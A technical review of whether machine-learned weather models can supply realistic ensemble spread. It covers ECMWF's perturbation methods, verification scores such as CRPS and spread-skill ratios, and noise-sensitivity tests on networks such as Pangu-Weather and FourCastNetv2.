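# Can AI weather models supply ensemble spread? Perturbation sensitivity, robustness and forecast uncertainty

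## How weather forecasters produce and use ensembles

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts for the same period that sample the possible outcomes. The forecasts, called members, start from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere's present state or use slightly different versions of the forecasting model, and they drift apart over time. Forecasters use this drift, called spread, to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. They measure it as the standard deviation of the members around their average, the ensemble mean. The European and American weather centres have run ensembles operationally since 1992. For most of that time, physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion and heating of the air, produced every member. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten those models on many accuracy scores while using a small fraction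 of the computing power. But a network with good accuracy scores may not produce members that drift apart by the right amount.

A single forecast is not enough because nobody knows the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in it grow. The review *Ensemble forecasting* stresses that the growth rate depends on the flow. The same model can therefore be reliable for a week in one weather pattern and for three days in another, and a single forecast doesn't show which case applies.

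### A decision that needs a probability

The Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called in Bangladesh, floods in most monsoon seasons, sometimes disastrously. In 2020 United Nations agencies, working with the Red Cross and the government, agreed on the forecast that would release aid money ahead of a severe flood. Under the rule set out in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021), agencies get ready when the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a river model driven by ensemble weather forecasts, gives a better than 50 per cent chance, ten days ahead, that the flow past the town of Bahadurabad will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days. The river reaches that level about once in five years. The agencies act in full when a national forecast for the next five days shows the water rising past a fixed level. On 4 July 2020 the forecasts triggered the rule, the UN's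 emergency fund released its money within four hours, and more than 220,000 people received help before the water became life-threatening.

ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs GloFAS once for each of the 51 members of its weather ensemble, which yields 51 possible river flows. For its river outlooks, ECMWF counts the members in a category and divides by 51, so "more than 50 per cent" means at least 26 members.

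Suppose that protecting against a flood costs C and an unprotected flood costs L. If the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection pays whenever p is greater than C/L. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the American forecasting centre NCEP, explains that this ratio is the user's best threshold for acting, and that someone with only one forecast has no threshold to choose, because the forecast either contains the flood or does not. When ECMWF compared its ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast in *Decisions, decisions*, the ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio.

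A user who acts when the forecast probability reaches 50 per cent can do fairly well with a bad ensemble, because the decision depends only on whether the middle member is above or below the critical value. At lower probability thresholds, errors in the spread matter more. Take a forecast flow with a mean of 80,000 cubic metres per second and a bell-shaped distribution. If the spread is 10,000, the chance of passing 100,000 is about 2 per cent; if the spread is 20,000, it is about 16 per cent. Someone whose protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents, and who therefore acts at 10 per cent, would act in the second case but not the first, even though the mean forecast is the same.

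Decisions with more than two options follow the same arithmetic. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, assign a cost to each action under each outcome, average that cost over the members, and pick the action with the lowest average cost. They apply the method to frost protection, heat warnings and how much wind power a producer should promise.

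None of this guarantees a correct forecast. When Hassan applied the Bangladesh rule to the record since 1987, the ten-day trigger was met five times, and the five-day trigger followed in only two of those cases. The agencies still kept the approach. A later version raised the threshold to a once-in-ten-years flow, and the July 2024 activation reached 478,140 people, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025).

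### How ECMWF builds its physics-based ensemble

ECMWF produces its ensemble, IFS ENS, with its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Twice a day, it runs 51 forecasts out to 15 days, on a grid of about 9 kilometres with 137 vertical levels. One of them, the control, starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere and uses the unmodified model. The other 50 are perturbed members. Each forecast takes 2,880 steps of seven and a half minutes.

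That best estimate is the analysis. ECMWF makes it by combining a short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, a procedure known as data assimilation (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The observations have errors and gaps, so the analysis has errors too, which cause initial-condition uncertainty. Model uncertainty would remain even with a perfect analysis, because the model is imperfect and leaves processes out. ECMWF perturbs the starting state in two ways to represent initial-condition uncertainty, and perturbs the model's physics to represent model uncertainty. The details below come from ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which covers the version in operation since 12 May 2026.

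In its ensemble of data assimilations (EDA), ECMWF repeats the assimilation 50 times. Each time it adds random noise to the observations, sized to match their estimated errors, and perturbs the forecast model and the surface conditions (soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice). This produces 50 slightly different analyses, and the differences between any two of them should be statistically similar to the error in the analysis. The analyses agree closely only where observations are dense.

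There is a practical snag. The EDA runs late, so the ensemble has to start from six-hour forecasts made from the EDA, and these lack the newest observations. ECMWF corrects for this by shifting the whole set towards the latest control analysis:

$$x_k = x_{\text{EDA},k} + F(x_c - \bar{x}_{\text{EDA}})$$

Here $x_k$ is the starting state of member $k$, $x_{\text{EDA},k}$ is the corresponding EDA state, $\bar{x}_{\text{EDA}}$ is the EDA average and $x_c$ is the control analysis. Since May 2026 the filter $F$ has kept only the larger scales, down to wavelengths of about 250 kilometres, so the smaller scales stay as the EDA produced them. Before that, shifting all scales could give a member a tropical cyclone with two centres, as ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* shows for Cyclone Freddy in 2023.

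**Singular vectors.** If the EDA captured every source of error accurately, it would be enough. It does not: the differences between its members grow too slowly during the forecast, and an ensemble that starts from the EDA alone ends up underdispersive, with too little spread for the errors it makes. ECMWF therefore adds perturbations chosen because they grow fast. A singular vector is a small change $x$ to the starting state that makes this ratio as large as possible:

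$$\frac{[E M x,\; M x]}{[D x,\; x]}$$

The square brackets are ordinary dot products. $M$ is a linearised version of the forecast model that carries the small change forward, in this case by 48 hours, and $D$ and $E$ define how to measure its size at the start and at the end. ECMWF measures size as energy, summed over contributions from wind, temperature and surface pressure. The leading singular vector is the perturbation whose energy grows by the largest factor over the 48 hours. Each later one grows the most among the perturbations orthogonal to all those before it. ECMWF computes 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics, with a few more around each tropical cyclone, and gives every member its own random mixture of them.

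Forecasters pick directions this way because the model state has around a billion dimensions and the ensemble has only 50 members. Purely random perturbations would mostly point in directions where errors shrink or stay the same size. A small spread could then mean either that the weather was predictable or that all 50 perturbations had missed the unstable directions in which the real error lay, and a forecaster could not tell which. According to the documentation, the EDA samples errors that have grown in the past, and the singular vectors sample errors likely to dominate from about day two onwards.

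The size of the singular-vector perturbations depends partly on a scaling factor, currently 0.0175, which ECMWF sets by trial so that the ensemble spreads adequately. Some of the spread in even this physics-based ensemble therefore comes from tuning, which is relevant to whether a neural network's spread should have to be derived without any.

**Random changes to the model physics.** A 9-kilometre grid cannot resolve individual clouds or gusts, so the IFS estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas called parametrizations. Since November 2024 ECMWF has varied those formulas with the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations scheme (SPP), so two members with identical starting states would still diverge. SPP perturbs 27 elements in the treatment of convection, cloud, radiation, surface exchange, vertical mixing and drag from mountains. Each element follows its own random pattern,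 which changes smoothly over distances of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and periods of 3 to 30 days. SPP replaced a scheme used since 1998, which perturbed the combined effect of the parametrizations instead of the elements inside each one.

ECMWF designed its first ensembles on the view that forecast errors come mainly from errors in the starting state. Studies at the time found that when two operational forecasts disagreed, the usual cause was a difference in their analyses of the starting state rather than in their models. ECMWF added model uncertainty later, as a correction.

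### What a learned weather model is

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past analyses to step the atmosphere forward in time. The usual training archive is ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF. To make a reanalysis, a centre runs one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations, so the record doesn't have the jumps that upgrades cause in the archive of a daily forecasting system. ECMWF is now producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, and expects to publish the first data towards the end of 2027.

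For example, Pangu-Weather, one of the first learned models to beat a physics-based one, was trained on 39 years of ERA5, from 1979 to 2017. The network takes in the state of the global atmosphere at one moment, described by five variables at 13 heights and four more at the surface. On a quarter-degree grid, this comes to about 70 million numbers. The network outputs the same set of numbers for a later moment, such as six hours ahead. Training compares that output with the ERA5 data for the later moment, adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this across the archive. Neither the network nor its training uses equations of fluid motion. The archive contains each starting state only once, so the network sees only one outcome for each.

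To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the network's output back in as the next input, a process called rollout. If $f$ is the network and $x_0$ the analysis, the six-hour forecast is $f(x_0)$, the twelve-hour forecast is $f(f(x_0))$, and so on. A fifteen-day forecast takes 60 steps, compared with 2,880 in the IFS.

ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS ENS, its own learned ensemble, makes forecasts more than 10 times faster than its physics-based system, IFS, and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Some of the saving comes from a coarser grid, 31 kilometres against 9, which has about a twelfth as many columns of air. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites much larger speed-ups, of 10,000 to 100,000 times, from the papers that introduced early learned models. Run time depends heavily on how many processors each system uses, so energy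 is probably a better measure of the resources an extra member needs. Taken at face value, ECMWF's energy figure implies that the energy used for 51 IFS members could produce about 50,000 AIFS ENS members. An ensemble of that size could sample a one-in-a-thousand outcome dozens of times, while 51 members would nearly always miss it.

Learned weather models are either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic model gives one output for each input, and developers usually train it to minimise squared or absolute error, which tends to smooth the forecast. Getting an ensemble from it requires changing the input or swapping in another trained network. A probabilistic model also takes random noise as input and is trained to sample the range of outcomes, so each new draw of noise gives a new member from the same starting state. The table lists the main models of both kinds, with the year of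 the first paper unless it gives a date of operation.

| Model | Maker | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA and partners | 2022 | Deterministic |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 2022 | Deterministic |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 2022 | Deterministic |
| NeuralGCM | Google Research | 2023 | Physics equations for large-scale flow plus a network for the rest; both kinds exist |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | 2023 | Probabilistic |
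| Aurora | Microsoft | 2024 | Deterministic |
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | Operational February 2025 | Deterministic |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Operational July 2025; version 2, May 2026 | Probabilistic |
| FourCastNet 3 | NVIDIA | 2025 | Probabilistic |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Probabilistic |

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. In *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind describes it as the first global weather model to generate forecasts every hour of the day.

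### Where the spread can come from

An ideal ensemble would draw its members from the distribution of future states $x_t$ given the observations $o$. That distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(x_t \mid o) = \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid o)\, dx_0$$

The factor $p(x_0 \mid o)$ describes initial-condition uncertainty, the range of starting states that the observations allow. The factor $p(x_t \mid x_0)$ describes the uncertainty that remains once the starting state is fixed. IFS ENS samples the starting states with the EDA and the singular vectors, and samples the remaining uncertainty with SPP.

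A learned ensemble need not copy that division. A centre can run a deterministic network from many perturbed starts, as Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) did with Pangu-Weather in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*. They point out that this method can only account for initial-condition uncertainty. The supply of realistic starts is also limited, since the EDA provides 50 and each one requires a full assimilation. A centre can instead give a probabilistic network one starting state and let the noise produce all the spread, as NeuralGCM's ensemble version does, or it can use perturbed starts and noise together.

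ECMWF has tried two of these approaches in daily operation. The first version of AIFS ENS started from the same perturbed states as IFS ENS and added noise inside the network. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson found that it had too much spread for a range of variables above the surface. They thought this was probably because ECMWF had sized the initial perturbations for a model with larger errors. Version 2 starts every member from the control analysis, so only the noise separates them.

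All these designs assume that the network responds realistically to small perturbations. Two slightly different atmospheric states diverge at a rate that depends on the size and shape of the difference and on the weather that day. A physics-based model gets much of this behaviour from its equations. A network must learn it from training, which never included two nearly identical starting states with different outcomes. The first question is whether a learned model's forecasts separate as the atmosphere's own trajectories would when the starting states differ as real analyses do. The second is whether, where they do not, noise inside the network, alone or combined with perturbed starting states, can produce a spread that matches the forecasts' actual errors.

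## What makes ensemble spread adequate

An ensemble has adequate spread when, over many forecasts, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member. Meteorologists call such an ensemble reliable, or calibrated. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) defines this as exchangeability, which means that the joint probability distribution of the outcome $y$ and the members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ stays the same when they are reordered. For means, variances and correlations, this amounts to three conditions: each member has the same long-run mean as the truth, each has the same long-run variance as the truth, and two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth. If the members agree with each other more closely than with the truth, the ensemble is overconfident.

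Nobody can check on a single day whether an ensemble is exchangeable with the truth, because only one outcome occurs. The usual tests therefore average over many forecasts and check some consequence of exchangeability. An ensemble can pass several of these tests without being exchangeable.

### The spread-error relation

Suppose that on a given day the $M$ members and the truth are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The error of the ensemble mean has two parts:

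$$\bar{x} - y = (\bar{x} - \mu) - (y - \mu)$$

The parts are independent, so their variances add. An average of $M$ draws has variance $s^2/M$, and the truth has variance $s^2$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$E\left[(\bar{x} - y)^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{M} + s^2 = \frac{M+1}{M}\, s^2$$

Taking square roots shows that the root mean square error (RMSE) of the ensemble mean should be 1.054 times the spread for nine members and 1.010 times the spread for 50. A nine-member ensemble whose error is 5 per cent larger than its spread therefore has adequate spread. Assuming independence shortens the derivation, but exchangeability alone gives the same result.

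Papers on learned models usually report a spread-skill ratio, which *GenCast* (2023) defines as

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \cdot \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}$$

A ratio below 1 suggests too little spread (underdispersion), and a ratio above 1 suggests too much. To get the spread, one computes the ensemble variance of each forecast (dividing by $M-1$), averages it over dates and places, and then takes the square root. Averaging the standard deviations instead would give too small a number whenever the spread varies.

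*Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) points out that forecast bias and observation errors both raise the RMSE. Either can therefore push the ratio of spread to RMSE below 1 even when the spread is correct. For example, if a temperature ensemble with a correct spread of 1 °C has a constant bias of 0.5 °C and is verified against observations with random errors of 0.5 °C, the ratio falls to 0.82, but increasing the spread would be the wrong correction.

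A stricter test groups the forecasts by their spread, since in a perfect ensemble the spread matches the average error within each group as well as overall. *Ensemble forecasting*, the ECMWF review, applied this test to 89 forecasts from early 2006, sorting 192,240 pairs of spread and error into 20 groups. The forecasts were of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about five and a half kilometres up, over the northern mid-latitudes. At five and ten days, the spread predicted each group's average error fairly accurately. At two days, the errors were smaller than the spread in the high-spread groups and larger in the low-spread groups, so the ensemble exaggerated the difference between more and less predictable situations. Some of the success came from geographic differences in the usual spread. At day five, the error in the highest-spread group was about 4.5 times the error in the lowest,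 but this factor fell to 2.7 after dividing out each place's usual spread.

Small ensembles score too low on this test because part of the variation in their spread is sampling noise. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found that, in ECMWF's forecasts for the weeks beyond the medium range, ensemble size alone could account for the relation between spread and error over about 85 per cent of the area.

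### A score for each forecast

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole forecast distribution against one outcome:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - H(z - y)\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, which for an ensemble is the fraction of members at or below $z$. The step function $H$ is 0 below the observed value and 1 above it. The score has the units of the variable, and lower is better. For a single forecast it equals the absolute error, so a lone forecast and an ensemble can share one scale. For an ensemble, the integral works out as

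$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{l}|x_m - x_l|$$

This is the members' average distance from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other.

Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 17 °C, and the observed temperature is 13 °C. The members' distances from the observation are 3, 1 and 4 °C, which average 2.67 °C. The distances between members are 2, 7 and 5 °C. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 28, and dividing by 18 gives 1.56 °C. The score is 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 °C. The integral gives the same answer, because (1/3)² over the two degrees from 10 to 12, (2/3)² over the degree from 12 to 13, and (1/3)² over the four degrees from 13 to 17 add up to 10/9.

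This formula penalises small ensembles. The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it understates how far apart the members are. A perfect ensemble of $M$ members therefore has an expected score $(M+1)/M$ times that of an infinite ensemble from the same distribution, which is 50 per cent worse for two members and 2 per cent worse for 50. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) worked out this effect. Replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$ corrects it. In the example, 28 is then divided by 12 instead of 18, and the score drops to 0.33 °C. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if it favours members that behave as though they and the observation came from the same distribution. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* that the ordinary version favours members that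 are too close together.

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) explains that if every member but one equals the observation, the last member can take any value without worsening the fair score. Developers who train networks on this score therefore often use an "almost fair" blend of the two versions. The fair correction also assumes that the members are independent draws, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) stresses. Any procedure that adjusts each member based on the others violates this assumption.

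### Rank and PIT histograms

A rank histogram counts, over many forecasts, how often the outcome falls in each position among the ensemble members sorted from lowest to highest. With $M$ members there are $M+1$ positions, which are equally likely if members and outcome are exchangeable. A 50-member ensemble should then have the outcome fall outside its range about 4 per cent of the time (2 positions out of 51).

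A U-shaped histogram means the outcome falls at or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often, which forecasters usually read as underdispersion. A dome suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests bias.

Some methods produce a continuous probability distribution instead of ensemble members, including one of the statistical methods that Bülte and colleagues applied to Pangu-Weather. The equivalent check for these forecasts is the probability integral transform (PIT) histogram. The PIT value, $F(y)$, is the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the observed value $y$. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 22 °C, the PIT value is 0.84. If the forecast probabilities are correct, the PIT values from many forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The histogram's shapes have the same meaning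 as in a rank histogram.

### Ensembles that pass and still mislead

A 50-member ensemble for the temperature on 4 July, drawn from the values recorded around that date in past years, is reliable in a stable climate. *Ensemble forecasting* counts a sample from the climate distribution as a perfect ensemble. But the forecast is the same every year, so it gives no information about a particular 4 July. It lacks resolution, the ability to sort days into groups that turn out differently. ECMWF's *Forecast verification using information and noise* notes that post-processing can correct poor reliability, to the extent that one can diagnose it, but cannot add resolution. The CRPS reflects differences in resolution. For a bell-shaped distribution and a large, perfect ensemble, the expected score is 0.56 times the standard deviation. If July temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, the climatological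 ensemble scores about 2.3 °C, while a reliable forecast with a spread of 1.5 °C gets a better score of about 0.85 °C.

Adding random noise to an ensemble can correct its spread-skill ratio without improving anyone's decisions. Suppose that half of all days are quiet, with forecast errors of typical size 1, and half are stormy, with errors of typical size 3. A large ensemble has a spread of 1 every day. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the ratio is 1/√5, or 0.45. Adding independent noise with variance 4 to every member raises the spread to √5, or 2.24, and the ratio to exactly 1. The ensemble now gives a 3.7 per cent chance, every day, of a value more than 4 units above the mean. The true chance is about 9 per cent on stormy days and practically nil on quiet ones. Someone who acts when the forecast chance reaches 5 per cent would therefore never act, even on stormy days. Grouping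 the forecasts by spread reveals the problem, because every day has the same spread.

Adding noise can also hide a fault that could have been corrected. Dirkson and Buehner analyse an idealised ensemble whose members swing twice as far from normal as the real weather does. Measured in units of the real weather's variance, the ensemble variance is 0.4 and the mean squared error is 1.0. The ensemble needs less spread, even though its rank histogram is U-shaped, which is usually taken to mean that it needs more. Halving every member's departure from normal brings both the variance and the squared error down to 0.1, and the ensemble is then truly reliable. If the forecaster instead adds noise with variance 0.6, spread matches error and the histogram becomes flat, but the squared error stays at 1.0, ten times as large as it would be after halving the departures.

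Dirkson and Buehner found a related pattern in five-day summer temperature forecasts for the south-eastern United States from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. After they removed the average bias, spread and error agreed and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the members varied too much over the season and the forecasts overstated the chance of unusually high temperatures. They recommend measuring bias, variance and correlations separately, because errors in one can cancel errors in another.

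Too much spread in one region can also cancel too little in another. Suppose the ensemble variance is 3 and the squared error is 1 between 30° south and 30° north, which is half the Earth's surface, and the numbers are reversed elsewhere. Both global averages are 2, so the global ratio of spread to error is 1, although the local ratio is 1.73 in one half and 0.58 in the other. A rank histogram can likewise be flat when it pools forecasts that are too warm, forecasts that are too cold and forecasts that have too much spread.

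An ensemble can have the correct spread at every grid point and still give the wrong spread for totals over an area. Shuffling the 50 values among the members of a good 50-member ensemble, separately at each grid point, leaves the mean, the spread, the CRPS and the outcome's rank at that point unchanged. But each member becomes a patchwork of 50 different weather maps, with jumps between neighbouring points that no real atmosphere could produce. Suppose a river catchment covers 100 grid points, each with a rainfall spread of 10 millimetres, and the main uncertainty is whether one large rain band arrives. The points get wet or stay dry together, so the spread of the catchment average is also about 10 millimetres. After the shuffle it is about 1 millimetre, and a river model run on the shuffled members would produce 50 almost identical flows.

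### Spread by spatial scale

To catch this kind of fault, researchers look at how the differences between members are distributed over patterns of different sizes. For wind, the standard quantity is the difference kinetic energy (DKE). If $u$ is the east-west wind and $v$ the north-south wind, the kinetic energy per unit mass is $\frac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$, and Chen and colleagues define

$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

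where the variances run over the members. The name fits, because this is the average kinetic energy of the difference between two members' winds: the mean of $(u_1 - u_2)^2$ is $2\,\text{var}(u)$, and the factor of one half cancels the 2. Some studies average the DKE over the globe, weighted by area, as *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) does. Others break it down by wavelength.

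The breakdown treats the wind field as a sum of waves on a sphere. Wavenumber $n$ corresponds to a wavelength of roughly 40,000 kilometres divided by $n$, so $n = 10$ is about 4,000 kilometres, the scale of large highs and lows, and $n = 100$ is about 400 kilometres. Most of the energy is in the long waves. At the shorter wavelengths that Chen and colleagues studied, it falls roughly as $n^{-3}$, so halving the wavelength cuts the energy about eightfold. Small scales therefore contribute little to a global total, and two ensembles with the same total can differ greatly at those scales. Shuffling would move much of the DKE to the shortest wavelengths the grid can represent.

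The DKE at each wavelength has a ceiling. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of a particular wave in two members. The average squared difference is

$$\overline{(a-b)^2} = \overline{a^2} + \overline{b^2} - 2\,\overline{ab}$$

While the members still resemble each other, the last term nearly cancels the other two. Once they no longer resemble each other at all at that wavelength, this term averages to zero and the difference has twice the energy of either member, which means the error has saturated. At the longest wavelengths, all members share permanent features, such as the average position of the jet stream, so the error saturates at twice the energy of only the part that varies.

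In the IFS ENS forecasts that Chen and colleagues examined, started on 26 June 2021, the DKE at 400 kilometres was at its ceiling from the start and stayed flat. The members already disagreed about winds on that scale, while their differences at longer wavelengths kept growing. Forecast errors also approach their ceiling sooner at shorter wavelengths. For the winter of 2016–17, ECMWF compares the squared error of its 500 hPa height forecasts at each scale with the ceiling for that error, which is twice the squared departure from climatology. By day ten, errors at wavelengths between 650 and 2,500 kilometres were approaching the ceiling, but the forecasts still contained useful information about the longer planetary waves.

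### Why smooth forecasts score well

The same factor of two applies to the error of a single forecast. At long lead times, even a perfect model produces a realistic weather map unrelated to the one that occurs, so its squared error is $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the weather's variance about its normal state. The mean of a large perfect ensemble approaches the climatological average, and its squared error is only $\sigma^2$. The single forecast's RMSE is therefore √2 times as large, or about 41 per cent higher. These are the cases $M = 1$ and $M = \infty$ of the spread-error relation. Brenowitz and colleagues credit the result to C. E. Leith, who derived it in 1974.

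A developer can lower the RMSE of a single forecast by making it less realistic. If a forecast's departures from normal have the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the real ones and a correlation $\rho$ with them, its mean squared error is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Multiplying every departure by $\rho$ makes the departures too small, but it lowers the error to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$.

| Correlation with the real weather | RMSE, full-strength forecast | RMSE, damped forecast | Reduction |
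|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 0.44σ | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 0.87σ | 13% |
| 0 | 1.41σ | 1.00σ | 29% |

The damped forecast has the same correlation with reality as the original, so it contains no more information, but it underestimates every storm and heatwave. ECMWF (2015) tells its users that too little variability is bad in a forecast model, even though it lowers the RMSE, but can be good in a single forecast post-processed for an end user. Ensemble members need realistic variability, because if they are all too smooth, the ensemble will underestimate the chance of extremes.

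Brenowitz and colleagues measured how much this affects rankings of learned models. They built ensembles from archived single forecasts for 2018, each with nine members that forecast the same moment but started 12 hours apart. Scored as single forecasts, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, and GraphCast's lead grew with time. Scored as ensembles, all three were virtually tied, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500 hPa height at many lead times. GraphCast's members had less spread for a given error, which the researchers attributed to its training on forecasts of several steps. The method cannot be used for real forecasts, since four of the nine members start after the nominal starting time. The later starts are also more accurate, so the members are not exchangeable and a spread-error ratio of 1 is not the right target. Brenowitz and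 colleagues instead used the physics-based model, put through the same procedure, as the standard of comparison.

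## Sensitivity, robustness and convergence are different properties

A centre that builds an ensemble by perturbing a learned model's starting state needs the perturbed forecasts to diverge. Researchers have added random noise to a network's input and got back almost the same hurricane track, or fed in pure noise and got back smooth weather maps. These results do not establish that such networks cannot supply spread, because that conclusion confuses four different properties. Researchers test most of these properties in the same way, by changing the input and looking at the output, which makes them easy to confuse.

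### Four properties

Sensitivity is how much a small difference between two starting states grows. If two forecasts start a distance $\|\delta_0\|$ apart and are $\|\delta_\tau\|$ apart after a time $\tau$, the sensitivity is the ratio $\|\delta_\tau\| / \|\delta_0\|$. It depends on the shape and position of the initial difference. Slightly moister air ahead of a developing storm may change the forecast a lot, while the same change over a calm ocean may hardly affect it.

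Robustness is the accuracy a forecast keeps when its input contains errors. Measuring it requires comparing the forecasts with the actual weather as well as with each other.

Convergence, or denoising, means that differences shrink as the model pulls its inputs back towards realistic weather. The model may turn two noisy inputs into the same forecast or into two different forecasts that are equally realistic. An ensemble loses its spread only in the first case.

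Long-run stability concerns a single rollout over months or years. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, distinguish three ways a rollout can become unstable. The global extremes of a variable can grow exponentially (blow-up), the forecast can lose its seasonal cycle, or energy at wavelengths below 400 kilometres can exceed the highest level in the ERA5 record.

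Two trivial models show that these properties are distinct. A model that outputs the average weather for the date, whatever its input, is stable and perfectly convergent. It is robust because noise never harms its accuracy, but its sensitivity is zero, so it cannot produce spread. A model that returns its input unchanged is also stable, with a sensitivity of exactly 1, but it keeps all the noise in that input.

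Some definitions of robustness don't clearly separate it from low sensitivity. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust model as one that handles imperfect inputs gracefully and gives a stable prediction. A model that always outputs the average weather would meet this definition.

### How noise can shrink while other differences grow

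Let $N$ be a network that advances the weather by one step, and let $\delta$ be a small change to the starting state $x$. Then

$$N(x + \delta) - N(x) \approx J\delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the network's derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. Over several steps the matrices multiply, so the difference after $k$ steps is about $J_k \cdots J_2 J_1 \delta_0$. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) tested this approximation on an early neural forecasting system. It compared $J\delta$ with the difference between two actual runs, and the two agreed reasonably well as long as the perturbation was small.

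Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions that it stretches or shrinks by fixed factors. The factors are its singular values $s_i$, and the directions are the singular vectors that ECMWF uses to perturb its physics-based ensemble. If the perturbation has a component $c_i$ along direction $i$, its new length is given by

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 c_i^2$$

Random noise has components of roughly equal size in every direction, so its growth factor is roughly the root mean square of all the $s_i$. That average can be far below 1 even when a few of the $s_i$ are well above 1.

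Suppose the state has 100 directions, and at each step the network multiplies 99 of them by 0.2 and the remaining one by 1.3. A perturbation with a component of 1 in every direction has a length of 10. After one step, the 99 shrinking components have a combined length of 2.0 and the growing one is 1.3, so the total length is 2.4. After two steps, these components are 0.4 and 1.7. From then on, the perturbation consists almost entirely of the growing component.

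| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, equal parts in all directions | 10 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Length, all in the growing direction | 10 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 28.6 |

The first perturbation shrinks, then grows, and needs nine steps to regain its original size. The second starts at the same size but grows immediately and is ten times as large by step four. Someone who tested this network with random noise for two steps would conclude that it erases differences.

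In a real forecast $J$ changes from step to step with the weather, so a direction in which perturbations grow today may be one in which they shrink tomorrow. Growth also stops when the forecasts no longer resemble each other. The toy case leaves out both effects, but Pangu-Weather behaves much like it. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, looked for the directions in which perturbations to that network's input grow north of 35°N, where the state has 13 million variables. Their method needs only the forecast model. It starts from random noise, runs the network with and without the perturbation, and takes the difference between the two 24-hour forecasts. It then removes any overlap with the directions already found and uses the result as the next perturbation. They repeated this until they had 96 directions.

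In a typical case, from 15 January 2025, the network stretched just under a third of those 96 directions. The share among all 13 million is probably much smaller, since the search favours directions that grow. Winkler and Denhard also averaged daily forecasts over three winter months. Random noise lost much of its size in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to regain it, while perturbations along the leading singular vectors grew from the start. In the case they examined closely, the surviving noise had formed patterns resembling the singular vectors by 48 hours, as expected from the toy map.

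### What the noise tests found

Lizerbram and colleagues tested FourCastNetv2, a deterministic NVIDIA model, on Hurricane Florence, which struck the south-eastern United States in September 2018. They started 84-hour forecasts from the ERA5 state for 13 September and added random noise independently to every variable at every grid point. The noise ranged from 2 to 50 per cent of each variable's standard deviation, with 30 runs at each level. The standard deviation of near-surface temperature over the globe is about 20 °C, so 10 per cent noise shifts the temperature at each grid point by about 2 °C.

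The average distance between the forecast storm centre and the real one stayed low and roughly constant up to 10 per cent noise. It grew from 20 per cent upwards, though the tracks still generally went in the right direction at 50 per cent. The forecast storm was too weak and died out too soon at every noise level, including zero, so the weak intensity comes from the model itself. A forecast can therefore be robust to noise and still be inaccurate.

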